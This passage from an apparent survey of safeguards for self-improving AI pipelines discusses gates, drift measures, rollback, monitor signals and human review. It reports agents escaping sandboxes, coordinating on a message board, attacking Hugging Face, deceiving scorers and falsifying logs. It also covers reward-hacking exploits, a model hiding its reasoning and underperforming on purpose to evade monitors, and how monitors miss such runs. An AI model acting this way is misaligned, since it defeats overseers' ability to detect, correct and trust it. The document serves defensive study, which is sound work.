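
The practical evidence for Soni's gate is slight. In one run on real hardware, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected a candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. Soni wrote both the system and its tests, and acknowledges that the results are self-graded. The exhaustive checks cover simplified models with at most 291 states and leave out the learned components, such as the one that assigns risk scores.

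*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) leaves much more of the system open to change. Its coding agent can rewrite its own tools, prompts and core code. The agent's owner chooses one of three modes. The strictest blocks all edits to the agent's own code, the middle one allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and the loosest allows edits to those files if the edits pass review.

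AI models review proposed changes. Before they see one, ordinary software runs fixed checks and computes a fingerprint, a short code that depends on the exact text of the edit. After the review, the software computes the fingerprint again and stops the process if it differs. The edit cannot pass if too few reviewers respond. A further review of the effect on the whole codebase runs only if the owner has selected the larger of two context settings.

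The longest public test is of an agent called Hope, which has talked with about 3,600 people and edited its own code since February 2026. After 161 days, reviewers had checked 1,522 of its attempts to edit itself, and its history contained 1,085 self-modification commits (saved changes). The reviewers had recently blocked 63.5% of attempts. That rate alone doesn't show whether they blocked the right changes, and Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report how many rejected edits were sound or how many accepted ones later proved harmful. At the 1% risk in the example above, 1,085 accepted changes would include about 11 harmful ones.

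Hope is also just one agent with one history, and Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that the reviewers may share Hope's blind spots. Ouroboros's high benchmark scores don't show that the gate works, because the agent's self-editing was switched off in those runs.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the improvement procedure editable. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed process decides what the agent should try to improve. A hyperagent is one program that contains both the agent that solves tasks and the agent that writes modifications, and it can rewrite both. In experiments, hyperagents added features such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance, and some of these improvements also helped in a new field.

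Editing this procedure changes the kind of proposals that reach the gate. Error rates that a team measured in early rounds may then be wrong for later ones, so the team has to measure them again. In the main experiments, the agent could not change the evaluation process or the rule for choosing parents. The researchers also kept the underlying language models frozen and used sandboxes and human oversight.

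*Hyperagents* cautions that results under these conditions do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. It notes that a fully self-referential system could also modify parent selection and evaluation, and it includes a preliminary experiment on parent selection. Letting the system edit its evaluation would be riskier because it would make reward hacking easier.

### Target cases and control cases

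A higher total score can hide damage to cases that used to work. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) uses a promotion rule designed to reveal this damage. The system answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A second part of the system examines poor answers and attributes each one to a cause, such as missing documentation, a failed search or a mistake by the language model.

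Jiang and colleagues improved this diagnostic part one change at a time. Before each test, a person listed the target cases that the change should improve and the control cases that it should leave alone. They accepted the change only if the targets improved and the controls stayed stable. They accepted three of the 12 changes they tried. Agreement with human experts rose from 108 to 123 of 150 cases, and from 35 to 40 on the 52 cases kept out of the design work.

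They also edited a prompt without changing its meaning. This edit changed 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another, and only two of the changed diagnoses were the same in both runs. Two of the three accepted changes raised the total by only three cases each, so the total alone would have been weak evidence for them. Requiring the target cases to be named in advance makes such small gains easier to interpret.

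The same method revealed a trade-off in the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot often asked for more information when it already had enough to answer, so the team tested a new prompt on 288 questions. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the underlying model, the old prompt led to 145 clarifying questions in one run and 128 in a repeat, while the new prompt led to 101. That is 44 fewer than in the first run, but 17 of those could be due to variation between runs, since the old prompt's count fell by that much when the test was repeated.

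The new prompt also made the opposite fault more common, with the chatbot failing to ask for information it needed in 9 cases, compared with 4 in the repeat of the old prompt. With GPT-5.6, clarifying questions fell from 68 to 37, and needed questions that it failed to ask rose from 17 to 24. Behaviour on the control questions changed too, so the experiment could not show whether the effect came from the new instruction itself or from changing the prompt at all. Jiang and colleagues leave such trade-offs to experts.

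A control set can also miss rare damage. If a change breaks one case in 50, a control set of 30 random cases will show no failure about 55% of the time. Stable controls therefore lower the risk of an accepted change but don't eliminate it.

The evidence comes from one facility, and about two thirds of the 150 cases had a label from only one expert. The promotion rule has also had little testing in everyday use. AskALCF can draft documentation to fill gaps, but the people responsible for the documents have not yet merged any drafts into the live system.

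### Measuring drift from the original

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) try to quantify drift. They had the language model Qwen3-8B revise its work for up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks, split equally among programming, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. After each cycle, the system used feedback on the last answer to write the next prompt.

Their Goal Drift Index compares the current answer with the first one:

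drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × format + 0.29 × distribution

The change in meaning is the distance between numerical representations of the two texts, scaled so that 0 means identical, 0.5 unrelated and 1 opposite. The vocabulary term compares word frequencies, and the format term compares features such as length, line count and whether the text contains code. The last term compares a set of recent answers with the original set. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to examples that people had labelled as showing drift or not, and got a threshold of 0.44.

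Measuring from the original answer prevents a long series of small changes from going unnoticed. However, the index measures how much the text has changed, not whether the change is harmful. An answer in the same format with an unrelated meaning and entirely different words would score

0.38 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.31

before the distribution term, which is still below the threshold. An inserted "not" could reverse a safety instruction and hardly move the index. Conversely, a wrong first answer *should* change, and the index counts that change as drift.

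The system stops when any of these conditions holds:

- Quality has changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row.
- The estimated risk of losing earlier gains exceeds a threshold.
- The answer violates every one of the listed constraints.
- Drift exceeds its threshold.
- The run reaches the maximum number of cycles.

The rule on constraints is weak because an answer that violates most of them but satisfies one does not trigger it. On the truthfulness tasks, the researchers counted 170 violations, 91 of which involved fabricated information. They found none on the other tasks, where constraints such as valid code are easier to check.

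Quality scores rose from 0.67 to 0.80 in programming, from 0.69 to 0.81 in mathematics and from 0.68 to 0.70 in truthfulness, and average drift stayed below the threshold in all three. But there was no comparison run without the safeguards, so these results can't show that the safeguards prevented any drift. The paper also contradicts itself, reporting in one place that 27.5% of tasks settled on a stable answer and in another that 91.5% did, which matches its count of 173 out of 189. It attributes 117 losses of earlier gains to one task, although no task could run for more than 20 cycles.

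The timing of the failures still matters for how often people should check the system. In the 16 tasks that did not settle, instability crossed a threshold after 4.5 cycles on average. A person who reviewed the system every 10 to 20 cycles would usually notice the problem too late. Sahoo and colleagues suggest limiting runs to 5 to 7 cycles, since most of the gains come early.

Reviewing after a fixed number of cycles is a poor schedule for other pipelines, because one cycle may adopt nothing and another may replace the core of an agent. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful change is about 10% after 10 accepted changes and 18% after 20. A team could instead review after a set number of accepted changes, and immediately whenever drift crosses its threshold or a change affects permissions or tests.

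### Failures that persist after detection

A pipeline can keep running a faulty program even after it has detected the fault and has a correct program in its archive. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Darwin Gödel Machine team) studied how this happens, using small programs that must get permission before actions such as reading a user's data or writing a file. Each run began with a correct program. In most experiments, a language model then wrote two new versions per round, usually with instructions to reduce the program's running cost without weakening its permission checks.

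In some tasks, checking permission used 12 cost units, compared with 1 for the action itself. A program could use fewer units by remembering an earlier approval, but this is safe only while that approval still holds. In one recorded case, a user gave consent, the program made two permitted requests, and the user then withdrew consent, but the program made two more requests. A repaired version refused those two, but it used 50 units instead of 16 because it checked permission before every request.

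The environment recorded each action independently of the program, so a program could not hide a violation. The researchers also recorded whether each program completed its permitted work, because a program that refuses everything is safe but useless.

To find out why failures persisted, they changed one decision at a time and held the rest fixed:

| Held fixed | Varied | Unsafe programs |
|---|---|---|
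| The programs in 48 archives | Choose by old scores or by new tests | 22 with old scores, 0 with new tests |
| The current program, two proposals and their test results, in 14 cases where all three failed | Keep the current program or restore the original | 14 if kept, 0 if restored |
| 42 faulty programs and the feedback on them | Edit the faulty version or the original for six rounds | 14 from the faulty version, 1 from the original |

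The first comparison used OpenEvolve and parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. After eight rounds, the researchers changed the rules so that someone could cancel a permission at its source without changing the local record that many programs checked. Programs that had passed every earlier test became unsafe. All 22 affected archives contained a correct alternative, but the unsafe program still ranked higher on the old scores.

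In one archive, a program from the third edit had a stored score of about 0.108 but scored zero under the new tests. The pipeline kept selecting it by its old score up to the 100th edit, even though the archive contained correct programs from the 9th and 13th edits. Rescoring the archive replaced it as the selected program before the language model had written any new code.

A team that can apply the new tests at only one point should test the version about to run rather than its parent. In a related experiment with 72 runs, testing only the parents of new versions left 22 unsafe programs in use at the end. Testing the program before it ran left none, even though some parents were still unsafe.

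A common rule keeps the current program whenever no proposed replacement passes the tests. This is reasonable if the current program works, but if it has failed the same tests, the rule leaves a known fault running. A safer rule restores an earlier version that passes the current tests, or pauses the program if there is none.

In the third comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point, so the advantage of editing the original came mainly from weaker models, especially Qwen3 Coder. But a model's general ability is a poor guide to how often its changes will fail. When the rules changed in the 72-run experiment, 22 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 24 programs became unsafe, while all of Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. When the rules stayed the same, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Qwen3 Coder.

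In a study of 288 starting points over 12 rounds, the pipeline that fully tested every version finished with a correct program every time and still reduced running costs by an average of 43%. A pipeline that used only half the tests in the first three rounds and always edited the latest version reduced them by 61%, but only 193 of its 288 final programs were correct.

These savings don't include the cost of testing. If each version handled only one routine workload, the tests cost more than they saved. With 100 workloads per version, total costs, including testing, were about 63% of the original program's.

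Even the new tests missed some faults. On separate tests with unfamiliar combinations of events, 3 of 48 rescored archives still produced an unsafe program, compared with 25 when the pipeline used old scores. One program stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking one request updated that number, so an outdated decision on another request looked current.

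The tasks were small and artificial, each began with a correct program, and people supplied complete rules. In a separate test with simulated airline and shop customers, Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that repeated editing made unauthorised actions more frequent. The experiments show how failures can persist, but not how often they do in working systems.

### What rollback requires

To restore an earlier version of an agent, a team needs a complete copy of it. That includes its code, prompts, settings, stored memory and language model, since all of these affect its behaviour. Ouroboros can switch to a different model, so its old code might behave differently if the team doesn't restore the old model too.

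The team also needs provenance, a record of where each change came from and why the gate accepted it. In Soni's system, a person can trace any policy rule to the evidence behind it, the test report and whoever or whatever approved it, and can see which version of the policy applied to each decision. Such a record lets people find the decisions that a faulty rule affected.

The hardest part of undoing a change is usually listing everything that depends on it. Suppose people discover after 40 changes that the 12th was harmful. They can return to version 11 and lose the 28 later changes, some of which may be important repairs. Or they can remove only the 12th change, but nobody has tested the resulting program, and it may fail if later changes depended on the one removed.

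Data can also have dependencies. In Soni's memory system, deleting a record also deletes every record derived from it. Soni checked this property in a simplified model with 273 states. A pipeline that doesn't track these dependencies might remove a false fact but leave the summaries based on it.

A version that once passed its tests may no longer be safe. When Zhang and colleagues changed the permission rules, they retested the most recent program in each of 72 runs that had passed the complete old test suite. Twenty of these programs were now unsafe and another 15 were wrong in other ways. Ouroboros does not require another review when returning to an earlier reviewed version. This makes recovery quick but relies on the earlier review still being valid.

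Going back to the original program can also fail. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues introduced a requirement that every existing program failed, including the original. The pipeline had to pause until the language model wrote a program that passed, which took one round in 23 of 24 runs and two in the other. A rollback plan therefore needs to allow for a pause and for someone to do the work another way in the meantime.

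### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring an earlier version of a program does not undo what the program has already done. A team can recover a deleted file from a backup, but it can't withdraw a message that people have read or make someone forget private data. Hope has handled more than 220,000 public messages, and reverting its code would not change them.

Speed matters because harm can continue until the faulty version stops running. Ouroboros has an emergency stop outside the agent's normal message handling, so the operator can end every process without the agent's cooperation. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown, but they describe one in which nearly all of its unsaved work was deleted and a rescue mechanism started before the operator reset the system. A recovery tool that the agent can edit could eventually interfere with the operator's attempt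 to restore an older version, so the researchers keep the controls for stopping and replacing the agent in separate software.

A correct final version can also hide earlier harm. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited programs in 66 runs. All 66 ended with a correct program, but 39 had used an unsafe one earlier. An auditor who tested only the final versions would have found nothing wrong, so the pipeline needs to log what each version did while it was running.

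## Signals to watch while a pipeline runs

People who read a log only after a run ends can use it to explain harm but not to prevent it. To act sooner, a team needs a monitor, which is a program, an AI model or a person that follows the run and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The table lists seven signals a monitor can follow. Network use and written reasoning matter mainly when the generator is an agent that can run commands.

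| Signal | Failure it can reveal | Likely false alarms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search score rises but the held-out score does not | Overfitting to the search tasks | Chance, if the held-out set is small | Retest the best programs on fresh tasks before continuing |
| The best score jumps suddenly | An exploit or a broken scorer | A real discovery; a deliberate change to the scorer | Keep the program out of the archive until an independent check of its output |
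| The top programs are nearly identical | An exploit that has spread | Separate lines that reached the same good solution | Check one program and trace the group to its common ancestor |
| An edit falls outside the permitted area | A boundary that the system doesn't enforce | Automatic reformatting of a file | Reject the edit and look for earlier ones |
| Computing or network use is unusual | An agent outside its sandbox, or a runaway process | A harder task; a failing machine | Cut network access or pause the run, then investigate |
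| The monitor flags a larger share of runs | A change in the agents' behaviour, or a batch of impossible tasks | A new monitor; a different mix of tasks | Compare flags by severity, and run the old monitor on a fixed sample |
| Written reasoning mentions cheating or hiding | A deliberate exploit | An agent that considers an exploit and rejects it; a security exercise | Compare the reasoning with the actions, and repair the scorer |

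### Signals from the search

The best program's search score is normally above its held-out score, because the program was chosen partly for good luck on the search tasks. A widening gap is the useful signal. If the search score climbs from 62% to 80% in a week while the score on 200 held-out tasks stays at 58%, the gap has grown by 18 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the difference between two such held-out scores has a standard error of about 5 points.

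A small gap between a program's scores on the tasks used to select it and its scores on held-out tasks doesn't rule out an exploit, because a program that exploits the scorer will do equally well on held-out tasks that the same scorer marks.

A sudden jump is a better sign of that kind of failure. The exploit in Poudel and colleagues' long cache-eviction search raised the best score by about five points at once. A monitor can compare each new record with recent ones. If the last ten records each added less than half a point, a rise of five points is a reason to check the program before it becomes a parent. This check will miss small exploits. A real discovery can also produce a large jump, so it is better to hold the program back than to delete it, and the search can use other parents in the meantime.

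A monitor looking for near-identical programs should compare outputs and scores as well as code, because programs with different code can use the same exploit, as in the audit by Oved and colleagues. Legitimate programs can also produce matching results, as when several of Ishibashi and colleagues' circle-packing searches reached the same best score.

Edits outside the permitted area are the easiest to detect. Ordinary software can compare the locked code with a stored copy after every edit, with almost no false alarms. In Poudel and colleagues' long run, an alert at the first such edit would have revealed, well before the exploit appeared, that the boundary was not enforced.

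### How many alerts are real

Most runs are harmless, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. As an illustration, suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs are bad, and that the monitor detects 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

real alerts: 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alerts: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

The monitor raises about 109 alerts, of which 9 (about 8%) are real, and it misses one bad run. If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, the team spends about 36 hours finding the 9 real ones.

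A higher alert threshold removes false alarms but misses more bad runs. These figures are also illustrative:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 9.9 | 500 | 2% |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 10 | 41% |

The right threshold depends on how disruptive the response is. Pausing one run for half an hour causes little disruption, so a team can do it on weak evidence. An alert that wakes someone at night needs a higher threshold, because engineers who answer 100 false alarms for every nine real ones may start to dismiss them all.

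The total number of alerts is a poor measure of rare failures. If bad runs in the example doubled to 20, the expected number of alerts would rise only from 109 to 118. Chance moves the total by about 10 in either direction, so nobody watching it would notice the increase. Counting severe alerts separately makes the increase easier to see.

Real monitors can have alert rates much lower than 1%. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, from tens of millions of runs. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to review, and many came from deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this is weak evidence that it catches cases employees don't notice.

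OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on 54,218 tasks from past coding sessions. Each model continued the same sessions while another AI model simulated the tool responses. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's continuations (0.063%) at severity 3 or higher, compared with 73 (0.135%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Severity 3 covers actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Severity 4 covers actions that belong to a broader harmful plan, and only false alarms and synthetic tests have triggered it.

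The difference of 39 flags is nearly four times the variation expected from chance. But a lower flag rate can mean that the model behaves better or that the monitor catches less. In OpenAI's other tests, monitors generally had more difficulty with Astra, even when given both its reasoning and its actions. Astra also mentioned in 9.6% of the tasks that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although leaving out such tasks did not shrink the difference in flags. A team can distinguish better behaviour from weaker monitoring by planting known bad runs from each model and counting how many the monitor catches.

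### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in an automated evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents got around both restrictions.

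*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

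Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Repeated failure on one task is therefore a warning sign, and a reason to check whether the task has a solution before giving agents more time.

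Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. The agents believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not included such a check. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The difference matters because hiding the answers would not stop agents that are looking for weaknesses in the scorer.

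The outside inquiry spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, covered only dates and questions agreed with the company, and left out OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though Wijk and colleagues say this did not affect anything important to their conclusions except where noted. They had to rely on AI models to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts, and those models missed some of the tampering.

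OpenAI's report lists several signals that staff or monitoring tools had noticed, some of them weeks before the attack:

| Date | Signal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use message boards |
| 27 June | A security tool detected unusual network scanning | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
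| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared software service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter access, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation and linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July |

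The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face noticed the attack first and contained it without knowing who was responsible. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on 19 July, eight days after it began, and concerned later activity in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's staff made the connection when they found login details that Hugging Face had replaced after the intrusion.

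Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice warning signs and to act on them. The response seems to have been the larger problem. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July were real, and responders to the first had already identified the right evaluation. They repaired the service, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of communication between supposedly isolated agents. A more sensitive monitor would have produced more alerts without correcting that judgement.

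OpenAI had also concentrated its checks of written reasoning on internal coding agents and given less attention to research workloads such as this evaluation. When it later reviewed a training run for the main model involved, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The more serious kind of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, also rose sharply during that run, but a chart of all flagged communication would not have shown this because the overall rate stayed roughly level.

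After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and extended the monitoring of reasoning and actions to training runs and evaluations of its most capable models. It aims to cover every workload where a model can use tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule would have changed the decision of 27 June if responders had treated that alert as severe, because they would have had to show it was false to let the activity continue. OpenAI is also building tools to end an evaluation if nobody responds.

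OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, since the agents had been on the message board for days, but OpenAI made the assessment knowing what to look for. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the planned repairs. A fairer test would use planted incidents of a kind the monitor's designers haven't seen.

### What written reasoning adds

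A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it acts or answers. This text can show why an agent did something. For example, if an agent's experiment on a safety method fails, the code may look the same whether the agent made an honest mistake or underperformed on purpose. OpenAI cites this as a reason that monitoring only actions is insufficient.

The agents in the July incident showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which became one of the main sources for both investigations. Many wrote about deceiving the automated scorer, and some worked on ways to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained altered passages, though the alterations they saw were small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see.

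Wijk and colleagues suggest that this openness may come from OpenAI's training methods. OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning itself by hiding it from the graders whose scores serve as the reward.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task scores 0.3 on average and a successful exploit scores 1. A grader that reads the reasoning could give 0 to any agent that mentions an exploit, but an agent that used one without mentioning it would still score 1. Training would then favour leaving the exploit out of the reasoning, so agents would keep using it and the monitor would lose its evidence. If the grader can't see the reasoning, mentioning an exploit doesn't lower an agent's score.

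A self-improving pipeline can create the same pressure without training a model. If the gate rejects candidates only when the agent's reasoning mentions an exploit, the surviving exploits will come from agents that didn't mention them. An archive that also stores agents' prompts will then favour prompts that lead to short or uninformative reasoning. When a monitor finds an exploit by reading an agent's reasoning, the team should remove it and repair the scorer so that the exploit fails whether or not an agent mentions it.

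### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of the signal

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main tests, Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Monitors that saw only reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and left out evidence they needed. The difference narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length. Monitors that saw only actions did somewhat better on Astra, but OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to flaws in the tests.

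Other tests measured abilities that could help a model hide its reasoning. OpenAI ran some of them, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran others:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about how to write its reasoning (the institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time with no written reasoning (the institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
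| Deliberate wrong answers that a reasoning monitor caught after the model was told to hide them (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |

A model that can write its reasoning as instructed could also write misleading reasoning, and one that can solve harder problems without writing anything leaves a monitor less to read. The institute warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

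Most evidence of evasion comes from tests in which researchers told Astra to hide something. In one experiment, though, they had Astra attack a decoy system and told it only that a monitor would read its reasoning. Astra then wrote less, and the reasoning monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught all of them.

Keeping reasoning away from graders did not prevent this decline. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's reasoning was under no significant direct grading pressure, yet the model's control over its reasoning grew during training. OpenAI has not established the cause, but is quite confident that changes to the model's architecture do not explain the increase.

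Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside safety experts also feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

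There is still a strong case for keeping a model's reasoning readable to monitors. In OpenAI's tests where models weren't deliberately evading detection, monitors that could read the reasoning generally did much better than those that saw only actions. Astra also seems unable to hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. When researchers asked it to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while it worked on software, a monitor that saw everything always detected the extra work. A harmful plan that needs long written reasoning should therefore remain fairly visible, at least for this model.

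Deliberate underperformance needs much less reasoning. In a software test where researchers told Astra to do badly and hide it, the first layer of OpenAI's regular monitor caught 2.1% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. This is a serious weakness for a pipeline that asks agents to improve its own scorers or monitors, because poor work on those parts makes later failures harder to find. Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is already deliberately underperforming on safety tasks. His concern is not a measurement, and the UK institute found no sabotage of safety research in its tests without instructions to do badly.

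In a paper they co-wrote in 2025, several OpenAI researchers called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo. This fragility matters most when the reasoning looks innocent. If one run in 1,000 involves hidden misbehaviour and the monitor catches 90% of such runs, a run with no alert has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad. If the monitor catches only 11%, the chance is about 9 in 10,000, close to the original 10 in 10,000. In either case, an explicit plan to cheat is still good reason to pause a run.

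OpenAI is studying alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activations. It regards the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. For any of these monitors, a detection rate measured on one model may be badly wrong for the next, as with the fall from nearly 100% to under 11%, so the monitor needs retesting whenever a pipeline replaces its generator.

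## Human review when code arrives faster than people can read it

Monitors and gates send their hardest cases to people, and people don't read faster when a pipeline produces more. Suppose a company's engineers have a combined 40 hours a day to review code, and a careful review takes 20 minutes. They can review 120 changes a day, which is one fifth of the output if the pipeline produces 600. If every change has to wait for review, the queue grows by 480 a day, and after a five-day week it contains 20 days of work.

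### Four ways to use the same hours

The company can review every change less carefully, review a random sample, review only the changes that look risky, or slow the pipeline down. As an illustration, suppose that 6 of the 600 changes are harmful. A careful review catches 60% of the harmful changes it covers, and a four-minute review catches 15%. The company also has a rule for sorting changes by risk, and 80% of the harmful ones fall in the riskiest fifth. The daily averages would be:

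| Option | Changes reviewed | Harmful changes caught | Harmful changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four minutes on every change | 600 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 20 minutes on a random fifth | 120 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| 20 minutes on the riskiest fifth | 120 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Slow the pipeline to 120 changes | 120 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Quickly reviewing every change catches more harmful changes than carefully reviewing a random fifth only if a quick review is more than a fifth as likely as a careful one to spot a given harmful change. Here it is a quarter as likely, so quickly reviewing everything catches slightly more.

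Slowing the pipeline lets through the fewest harmful changes, but the company gives up four fifths of the useful ones. If the sorting rule put only 20% of the harmful changes in the riskiest fifth, reviewing that fifth would stop no more of them than reviewing a random fifth. A random sample stops few harmful changes, but it shows how common they are, including among changes classified as safe. A team can therefore spend most of its review hours on the risky changes and the remaining hours on a random sample of the others.

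Some open-source projects already seem to sort changes by risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests (changes proposed for others to discuss and approve) without any review. For agents' work, 69% of changes to tests, 41% of refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes went unreviewed. For people's work, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. The sample included no projects without agents for comparison.

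This order of priorities could be dangerous in a self-improving pipeline, where tests often determine the score and a weakened test can let exploits through.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that ran into this problem. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI coding tools that the company provided without spending limits. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

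The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The total number had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people acting as reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the median one had grown from 35 to 61 lines. Reviews changed as follows:

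| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in the early period, there were about 310 in the later period. The number with no human review rose from 11 to roughly 99.

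Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The company kept up by letting more work skip human review. Among pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

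The usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that review worked as well as before.

The merge rate records reviewers' decisions, so it can stay high because reviewers have become more lenient. Reverts are better evidence, but someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change. If the share of changes that were faulty doubled and the share of faults that people noticed halved, the revert rate would stay the same. Reverts also miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

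As a further check, the researchers counted bug fixes by the same developer in the same repository in the week after each pull request. Bug fixes were more common after AI-written pull requests, but so were new features, by about the same amount, so the developers seem to have been busier in general. The data did not record incidents or which lines each fix changed, and the results come from one company that was unusually keen on AI.

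### Fewer comments per line

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for a similar decline in open-source AI development. They collected pull requests from 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. For merged pull requests that a person had reviewed, they divided human comments on particular lines by the number of lines changed. They counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request so that a few long discussions would not dominate.

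In early 2024, people wrote about four comments per 1,000 lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for pull requests with traces of AI use and to 46% for the others. Throughout this period, about 80% of pull requests without such traces received some human review, so counting reviews would not have revealed the decline in comments.

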